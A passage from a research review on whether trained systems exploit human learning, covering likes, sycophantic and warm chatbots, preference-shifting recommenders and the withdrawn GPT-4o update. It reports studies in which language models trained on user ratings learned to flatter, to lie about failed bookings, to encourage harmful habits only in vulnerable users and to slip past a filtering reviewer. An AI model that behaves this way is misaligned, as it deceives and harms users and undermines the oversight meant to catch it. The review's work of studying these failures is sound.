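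For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which likes made no difference. When their recent rate of likes was high, Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, a difference of roughly eight hours. Forum users waited 8 to 18% less.

The fit shows that people's posting follows their likes as a reward learner's would, but not that the likes cause the posting. A holiday, for example, could give someone both more popular photos and more to post. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that appeared to come from other users but were controlled by the researchers. People took 10.9% longer between posts when each post earned 0 to 9 likes than when it earned 10 to 19. They posted about once every two minutes, so the difference was around 13 seconds.

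Likes can thus affect how often people post, at least briefly. Neither the posts nor the experiment shows that anyone posted more than they wanted to, and Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not directly address whether heavy use is addictive. People with more followers also responded less to likes, so approval may have less effect on people who get a lot of it.

### Flattery in a single conversation

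Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it tends to agree with or flatter its users whether or not they deserve it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models Reddit posts about personal conflicts, choosing ones where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

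Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic replies.

| What people rated | Imagined conflict | Their own conflict |
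|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +62% | +25% |
| Their willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| The quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They gave these ratings right after reading or chatting, so the experiments measured their intentions, not whether they later apologized or used the chatbot again.

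The results also depend on what the sycophantic reply is compared with. In the imagined conflicts, the other reply sided with the readers who thought the person was wrong, so criticism rather than flattery may explain part of the difference. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that offered several perspectives without taking a side. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

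### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. One group had no chatbot. The others each had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

People generally preferred asking friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. There was no detectable difference in how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by them, or how willing they were to accept that they might be wrong.

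The lower satisfaction fits the evidence that people judge an option partly by its alternatives. People felt less understood by the chatbot than by the people in their lives, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. This smaller gap statistically explained about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Easy sympathy from a chatbot may make an ordinary conversation with a friend seem worse, even if the friend is as kind as before. But the trial can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because the group without a chatbot did not fill in the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction.

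People's choices also differed from what they said they valued. In a survey of 228 people, those who rated support from someone close to them gave much more weight to understanding and reassurance than those who rated support from an AI. Yet when 500 other people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. They often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who preferred another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

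### A companion that people enjoy less and miss more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults. The researchers set a chatbot's warmth at five levels by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. Warm versions joked, described feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while cool versions were formal. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal topics or politics.

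The trial measured how much people liked the conversations separately from how much they wanted them to continue. Addiction researchers make the same distinction, because people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. People rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cool ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The sadness people reported when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions. People with warm versions also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, although four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

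Moderately warm versions appealed to people most and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off.

Some of the sadness may have had little to do with companionship, because it also grew among people using the cool versions, and mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. The two trials also differed in how these relationships developed. As the weeks passed, people felt less understood in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but more so in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The trials used different chatbots, topics and questions, so it is hard to predict how either group would have felt after a year.

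In a four-week trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that neither the chatbot's format nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. An earlier version had reported some effects.

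People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes, whichever version they had, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one was better or worse than going without.

Other research has found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger did. It also describes a six-week study in which students with a companion designed for wellness reported better well-being than students without one. But in another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The people who texted each other had first met briefly in person, which may have helped.

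Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, but only 439 of them took part again about a year later. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. Participants chose whether to keep using the app, so people who were becoming isolated may also have turned to it.

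### Liking, relying and being harmed

People can like a chatbot without relying on it, and can rely on it without being harmed. The table shows liking, reliance and harm separately for the experiments that varied flattery or warmth.

| Experiment | Liking | Reliance | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, one conversation | Better ratings for flattering replies | More willing to return | Less willing to repair a conflict |
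| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | More helpful and pleasant conversations | Weaker preference for advice from friends and family | Slightly lower social satisfaction, but no less time with others |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Warm versions more engaging at first, with a shrinking advantage | More sadness when conversations ended | No detectable health benefit, which is not the same as harm |

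The case for harm is the weakest of the three. Being less willing to apologize is harmful if the person was in the wrong, but some participants in the experiment may have had good reason not to apologize. Conversations that bring no benefit are harmful if they replace something better, such as an evening with friends, but the three-week trial showed no sign of this. No participants in any of the trials were told about the effects and then asked whether they would still choose the same chatbot. That question would come closer to measuring what they endorse on reflection.

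An optimizer scored on return visits would only need to make people rely on it. It could try several levels of warmth and keep whichever brought the most people back, which might be a moderate one. Likes on a social media app come from other users, but the app could attract more of them by showing a returning user's first post to more people. The profit-seeking adversary in the trust game used early generosity in a similar way.

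An operator could probably make a chatbot less warm without making it less useful, because people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated warm and cool versions about equally helpful. Letting users choose a style would protect them less, since many would choose the flattering one.

### How agreement could strengthen a false belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that their business idea is good. They ask a friend who approves of 90% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones. The friend's approval triples the odds, which raises the chance to 75%. Approval from three such friends, judging independently, would raise it to 96%.

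If a chatbot approves of 90% of ideas, its approval is little evidence that an idea is good. But someone who treats its approval like a friend's will gain as much confidence from three conversations with it as from three with an approving friend. They may then describe the idea with more conviction, which can lead the chatbot to agree more strongly and make them even more confident.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a formal model of this loop. A simulated user starts with equal confidence in two claims, one true and one false. Each round has four steps:

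1. The user states one of the claims as their opinion. The more they believe a claim, the more likely they are to state it.
2. The chatbot looks up two new facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. An impartial reply reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
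4. The user updates their confidence by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. To become 99% sure of the false claim, the user must hear 12 more replies for it than against it, because the odds must reach 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several levels of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users very rarely became 99% sure of the false claim. When every reply was sycophantic, half did, since the chatbot confirmed whichever opinion they had stated first. Even when 10% of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

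Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem without removing it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. The chance that at least one of the two facts supports the false claim is:

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

A user who states the false claim can therefore hear a true fact that supports it 64% of the time, although only 40% of all facts do.

This user's only mistake in reasoning is to assume that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also modelled a more careful user, who understands the way sycophantic chatbots choose their replies and tries to estimate how sycophantic this one is. The careful user was less likely to become sure of the false claim but remained vulnerable.

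A general result in probability limits that remaining risk. If a user starts at even odds and correctly understands how chatbots behave, they will become 99% sure of a false claim in at most about one conversation in 99. This is an average over the kinds of chatbot they consider possible, so a particular kind could mislead them more often. A careful reasoner can still drift toward a false belief, but much of the danger in the model comes from users treating flattery as an independent opinion.

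The simulated users also have no friends, books or other sources to consult. Chandra and colleagues mention almost 300 documented cases of real people who became convinced of outlandish beliefs during long chatbot conversations. In two of these cases, the users came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but still grew more convinced of their beliefs. These cases do not show how common the problem is, or whether the same people would have developed such beliefs without a chatbot.

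Experiments provide mixed support for the loop. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one, and their certainty did not grow over time. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that an AI instructed to strengthen people's political views failed to do so, while one that argued against their views made them less confident for up to 21 days. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people's political views more extreme.

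Open argument can create false beliefs more reliably. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the AI argued for the theory, people believed it more. They also trusted AI more afterwards than people whose AI had argued against it. A later correction reversed the effect on belief, and telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much less persuasive. The experiments tested persuasion within one conversation, so they do not show that repeated agreement strengthens a false belief.

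### Eight weeks of covert argument

If small remarks could gradually change what people believe, an optimizer would not need to argue openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

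Eight weeks of covert argument shifted people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects corresponded to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the effect of an open conversation would probably fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42% of the effect of one such conversation remained a month later. If the same share lasted here, about 8 of the 21 points would remain, still far more than covert argument achieved in eight weeks.

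Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their result is also evidence against the idea that an optimizer could easily shift opinions by slipping arguments into everyday chats. It is weaker evidence against the agreement loop, because the covert chatbot opposed what people already believed, while a flattering chatbot would support it.

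The experiment provides even less evidence about dependence. A covert argument can work only when its topic comes up, and someone who rarely discusses economic policy would hear few such arguments in eight weeks. A companion can be warm in conversations on any subject, and its users can enjoy the warmth without accepting any claim. Because the experiment measured political attitudes, it would not have detected the change in a person who kept the same opinions but developed a much stronger wish to keep talking to the chatbot. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth had a measurable effect on attachment within four weeks.

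### Evidence level

Approval as a reward reaches level 2. Controlled experiments show that likes can make people post sooner, that flattery can change how people judge a conflict, and that a warm chatbot can make people more attached to it. The evidence for lasting harm is much weaker, and the MIT and OpenAI trial found no significant effects from the types of chatbot and conversation it compared.

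The feedback loop in which repeated agreement strengthens a false belief remains at level 1 because the evidence for it comes mainly from simulations, and the most closely related experiments have conflicting results.

None of this reaches level 3, since researchers chose the flattery, warmth and likes themselves.

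## Which training signals reward exploiting people

An optimizer gains from making users more attached to a chatbot only if attachment raises something its score includes, such as ratings or return visits. Which human weaknesses are worth exploiting therefore depends on what the score measures and how far into the future it includes results.

### When changing the user pays

Suppose the commuter's video app can open with one of two clips. Clip A, from a familiar comedian, earns 1 point of engagement today and leaves the commuter unchanged, so tomorrow's session also earns 1. Clip B, the start of a long feud between two streamers, earns 0.8 today but makes the commuter want to know what happens next, so tomorrow's session earns 1.3.

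A program that counts only today's session picks A. A program that counts both sessions picks B:

A = 1 + 1 = 2

B = 0.8 + 1.3 = 2.1

Many programs give later rewards less weight. If a point tomorrow is worth *w* points today, B scores higher when 0.8 + 1.3*w* is greater than 1 + *w*, or when *w* is above two-thirds. B's advantage grows if the change in the commuter lasts. Over today and ten later sessions, with every session given full weight, A totals 11 points and B totals 13.8.

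B is not necessarily harmful. A language course could have the same numbers if a dull first lesson made the second more enjoyable. The score rises by the same amount whether the user has learned a skill or developed a craving.

A training signal that counts only immediate results is also unsafe. Suppose clip C has a misleading title that wins extra clicks today but annoys the commuter, who watches less tomorrow.

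| Clip | Today | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar comedian | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B: start of the feud | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| C: misleading title | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

When all three clips are available, the program that counts only today picks C, and the one that counts both days picks B. So a longer horizon removes the reward for tricks that users soon resent, but it adds a reward for changing users.

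A one-step recommender ranks items by the immediate response it predicts, such as a click, so it can favour tricks like C. Long-horizon reinforcement learning adds up rewards over many steps and can favour B. Language models trained on ratings are usually closer to the one-step recommender, because people rate a reply or a short conversation soon after reading it.

### How a short-sighted system can learn to change people

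A one-step recommender may still end up choosing B. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how this happens. It calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the learner would start acting on it with enough training.

The test for this was a game that a program plays against its own past choices. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and the one it made in the previous round.

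| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A program that always defects therefore averages −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Like showing clip B, cooperating gives up something now for a better position later. Programs trained to count only the current reward should defect, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

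Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Cooperation often spread, although each copy still learned only from its current reward. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to survive because cooperating had put them in a better position by the time scores were compared.

A company could do the same thing by accident. It might train every version of its recommender on immediate clicks, compare the versions after a month and keep the one with the most returning users. Choosing a version this way would reward effects on users' later behavior, which the training left out.

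Cooperation also appeared without any selection between copies. In three of five runs, a Q-learner that ignored future rewards kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last action, it mostly received the payoffs for cooperating after cooperating (0) and defecting after defecting (−0.5). Cooperation therefore seemed to pay more, even though defection pays more in any single round.

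Usage logs could mislead a recommender. Suppose clips like B always add 0.3 to engagement in the following session. Someone shown such clips every day then produces 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 a session, compared with 1 for someone always shown clips like A. A recommender that learned from these logs without accounting for users' histories would rate B above A on immediate engagement alone.

Krueger and colleagues largely prevented the problem in their game by moving the programs between separate copies of it, so that no program benefited from a change it had caused. In their simulated news service, selection between 20 recommenders made accuracy improve faster and users' interests drift further, and moving the recommenders between copies did not work well. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation by having each recommended article raise the user's interest in its topic. They were testing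 whether a change in training would increase the drift, not whether readers behave this way.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders on the same simulated users. Over ten rounds, each user chose from a list of items, and their preferences drifted towards what they expected the recommender to offer. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy.

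The researchers scored each recommender in three ways. The first, ordinary engagement, valued each item by the user's preferences at that moment. The second used the user's initial preferences. The third used the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Engagement | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
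|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement because it moved users towards preferences that were easy to satisfy. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The one-step recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far.

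The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%. The penalized recommender's high scores in the last two columns are expected, because its training rewarded those two measures directly. To use the penalty, a company would also have to estimate preferences it cannot observe. The penalty worked nearly as well when Carroll and colleagues replaced the true preferences with estimates from a model fitted to simulated users' choices.

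Neither alternative measure is obviously right. Someone who discovers opera through a recommendation may be glad that their original preferences changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when it can change what people want. Each may either allow undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

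*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a political change in users. A Q-learner recommended 30 posts in a row to a simulated user and earned a reward for every click. Each post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

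A made-up case shows why this could pay. If ten right-wing posts raised the left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40% to 75%, the expected clicks would be:

left-wing posts throughout = 30 × 0.4 = 12

right-wing posts first = 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16

The Q-learner found a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked and the second quarter mainly showing them right-wing posts. It then showed them left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarized in this simulation, and the Q-learner showed them what they already preferred.

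The polarizing strategy earned the Q-learner little extra reward, though. A simpler program recommended the first ten posts at random, then stayed with whichever source had gotten the most clicks per post. It earned similar rewards, although its random phase would also have polarized users somewhat. Even so, the Q-learner kept learning the polarizing strategy when training was repeated.

The simulated users in all three studies were programmed to be open to influence. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarization greatly simplified. The simulations therefore show that optimizers can find a way to change users if one exists, but not that real people can be changed in these ways. Dezfouli and colleagues tested their adversaries on people, so their results are stronger evidence on that point.

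### What ratings reward in a chatbot

Developers commonly train a language model on human judgments in two stages. First, they collect people's ratings of replies and use them to train a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a new reply. Then they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its replies higher scores. Some developers also use ratings from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in a chat window.

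If 70% of users approve of a flattering reply and 60% approve of a frank one, this training favours flattery. The system doesn't have to plan ahead or change anyone, because flattery is rewarded immediately, as clip C is. *Position* (2026) calls sycophancy a predictable failure when ratings reward affirmation. Cheng and colleagues add that developers have little reason to curb it, because it also increases engagement.

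Training on whole conversations does not necessarily solve the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training in which a chatbot wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. Its score from the reward model kept rising, while its score on a separate evaluation, MindEval, rose and then fell. The chatbot had learned tricks such as asking several questions at once. Many of these tricks also appear in training on single replies. They exploited the reward model, so they may not work on people.

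### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training on users' ratings could push a language model toward manipulating and deceiving users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies.

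In each round of training, the model held many conversations, and the researchers picked those with the highest and lowest ratings. They then trained the model to be more likely to reply as it had in the highest-rated conversations and less likely to reply as it had in the lowest-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. Most conversations had only one or two replies.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
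|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A choice that felt good in the short term | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

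The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in the larger Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

In these first tests, every user rewarded bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy-style talk, since many people would object to a therapist who encouraged them to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy test with a mix of users, some who rewarded such encouragement and others who rewarded good advice. The model could see a short background note on each user, like one a chatbot with memory might store.

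Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognize them and encouraged such behaviour almost only with them, while giving other users appropriate advice. The model had to treat the two groups differently to get the highest possible ratings. The notes on the vulnerable users initially described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also targeted them when the notes did not mention this.

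If an optimizer exploited a weakness that 2% of users have by treating everyone the same way, it would lose far more ratings from the other 98% than it gained from the 2%. With personalization, it can raise its ratings by targeting only the users who have the weakness.

In one version of the test, the model also wrote out its reasoning. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence about intent.

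### What safety training changed

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations. But they improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was.

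Those tests had already missed most of the problem. Training on user ratings often left the scores unchanged even when all users rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users did, the scores matched those of the original model. A general test lacks the cues that trigger the behaviour, and its average score would hide harm to so few users.

In the second approach, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, reviewed the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to ask whether the user was sure about travelling in such bad weather, which the reviewer was less likely to recognize as harmful. In therapy-style conversations, the reviewer removed most of the harmful examples, but the model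 could still learn from borderline ones that got through.

In exploratory tests, training on conversations of up to ten steps did not make the model significantly more harmful than training on one or two. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. In their settings, though, most of the reward for manipulation was immediate, so there was less to gain from training on longer conversations.

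As in the recommender studies, the researchers wrote the weakness into the simulated users. Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter as long as a small share of real users would give such ratings, which is plausible. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made a model better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right. But that study concerned the evaluators' mistaken judgments, not anything they learned through reward.

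Much of what the models did also did not exploit weaknesses in how people learn. Lying about a failed booking is deception. Encouraging a smoker comes closer, because approval could reinforce the smoking, but the conversations ended after the simulated users gave their ratings, so nobody measured what they would have done next.

### Rewarding return visits in working products

Clip B would earn the most reward in a product that could reward return visits directly, but that is difficult to do. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Pinterest, a service for finding and saving pictures. Return visits are rare and come late, and it is hard to tell which of the many pictures someone saw brought them back. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of data when there are so many possible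 recommendations.

Wang and colleagues therefore looked for earlier behaviour that predicted returns. They studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day a week for two weeks, about 4% of whom then became regular users. Saving pictures and following long chains of related ones, which Pinterest calls a rabbit hole, predicted that someone would become a regular user. After adjusting for how many pictures people had seen, those who browsed lightly across many topics were less likely to become regular users.

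The ranking system now gets credit for what people do after a recommendation, with less credit for later actions:

credit = value of first action + γ × value of second action + γ² × value of third action + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and saving a picture is worth 1, a save three actions later adds 0.81. The system also loses credit for pictures that people open and close within a second, which should discourage tricks like clip C.

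In field experiments, these changes raised engagement and return visits, and Pinterest has deployed them in its main feed, search and notifications. The experiments show that rewarding later behaviour works in a real product, but not why people came back. They may have found better pictures, or the system may have learned to draw them into long browsing sessions that they later regretted. Pinterest's staff chose the signals, but the ranking system learned which pictures produced them, so it would have found any weakness it exploited partly on its own.

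*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what such a search can find. The paper is about Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. They trained a program on records of real users to predict 39 kinds of behaviour, including whether someone would return, agree with the chatbot, report an insight or stop replying. At each point in a simulated conversation, the system wrote several replies and kept the one with the best predicted results.

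Choosing replies by the predicted chance that the user would return raised retention less than half as much as using a mix of 26 signals. A single reply rarely changed that prediction much, so the system had little basis for choosing one reply over another. But rewarding only the user's agreement achieved more than 90% of the mix's gain. The easiest way to get agreement is to tell people what they already believe, and Zhu and colleagues identify the result as sycophancy.

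Users also wrote shorter messages with fewer signs of distress when the system aimed for agreement or appreciation. Zhu and colleagues concluded that people were disclosing less, though the change could have been mistaken for an improvement in their mental health. One weighting they screened achieved even higher predicted retention by discouraging long messages, but they rejected it over the same concern about disclosure.

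The company instead deployed a version trained on the full mix, which includes signs of therapeutic progress. In an experiment with real users, this version increased both long-term retention and those signs. The study describes a company that found a possible exploit in simulation and chose not to release it. It doesn't show that Ash harms its users, though a competitor that measured only retention might have released the exploit.

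### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. The release began on April 24 and was complete the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had seen enough of the problem to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version.

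The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the shift worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also increased sycophancy.

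According to OpenAI, the model went beyond flattery. It also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. The company went with the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. When a trial asks people whether they like a flattering model, they will tend to say yes, for the same reason that ratings encouraged the flattery in training.

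Nobody at OpenAI seems to have set out to make a chatbot that flatters users, and the company's guidelines for its models discouraged flattery. This makes it the clearest case in which training, rather than a designer, led a deployed system to a human weakness. But OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that the ratings "likely" contributed. It also published no data on how this affected users, such as whether they made worse decisions or came to depend on the chatbot. In controlled experiments, flattery has made people more certain that they were right in a conflict, but those experiments used other models.

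In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people come to resent. But it could reward a chatbot for making people more dependent, as long as they stayed satisfied, just as counting a second session favours clip B. The effect would depend largely on whether OpenAI measured satisfaction by asking people to look back on their use or by counting how often they returned.

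### Addictive design in court

The best-known legal case concerns what companies designed, not what their systems learned. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The verdict held the companies liable for damaging the young woman's health by making their services addictive. In June, the judge refused their request to overturn it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the award at $6 million.

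Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta has appealed and disputes the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young people without concern for their well-being.

Even if the verdict stands, it would not meet the standard for level 4, because it attributes the harm to design and concerns only one person. A single case cannot show how often such services harm people or which feature is responsible.

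Design and discovery can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a designer proposes that videos play automatically, a trial shows that people watch for longer, and the company keeps the feature. The trial selected the designer's idea much as Krueger and colleagues' training selected the copies that scored best. The case for discovery would be stronger if a ranking system had learned, without instructions, to save its best clips for people who were trying to log off. A court or regulator would need the system's training objective, its records of what it showed to whom, and evidence of what the designers intended to establish this.

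### Evidence level

No case reaches level 4. The GPT-4o update comes closest, because a deployed system apparently learned to flatter from a reward based partly on people's ratings. To reach level 4, OpenAI or someone else would have to show that the ratings caused the change and that users ended up with something they would not have endorsed. The small trial before release establishes neither, since people may have liked the model for other reasons.

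The live experiments at Pinterest and Slingshot AI show that optimizers can increase how often real people return. Neither experiment established that the increase came from a weakness in learning, which level 3 evidence of exploitation requires. The simulated recommenders and the models that Williams and colleagues trained are level 1 evidence, because their users were programs written to have the weakness.

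## How to test whether a system exploits human learning

In OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o, people seemed to like the model. Most current evaluations take minutes, but a test for exploitation has to measure what a system teaches people over several weeks and whether they would have agreed to be taught it.

### What current evaluations measure

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of undesirable behaviour in chatbots. They gave each prompt once to each of 14 language models, all now old, and had three of those models judge all the replies, including their own. On average, 48% of replies showed the targeted behaviour. The rate was 13% for sycophancy and 77% for what Kran and colleagues call user retention.

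In this benchmark, "user retention" means that the chatbot tries to make friends with the user, especially by misrepresenting what it is. No users took part, so the 77% does not measure whether anyone came back. It also does not measure how often chatbots do this in ordinary use, because the prompts were written to provoke it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured effects on people in nine experiments, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They then either read cards that favoured one side or discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of moving participants towards one side. In some conversations, they also instructed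 it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side changed sides.

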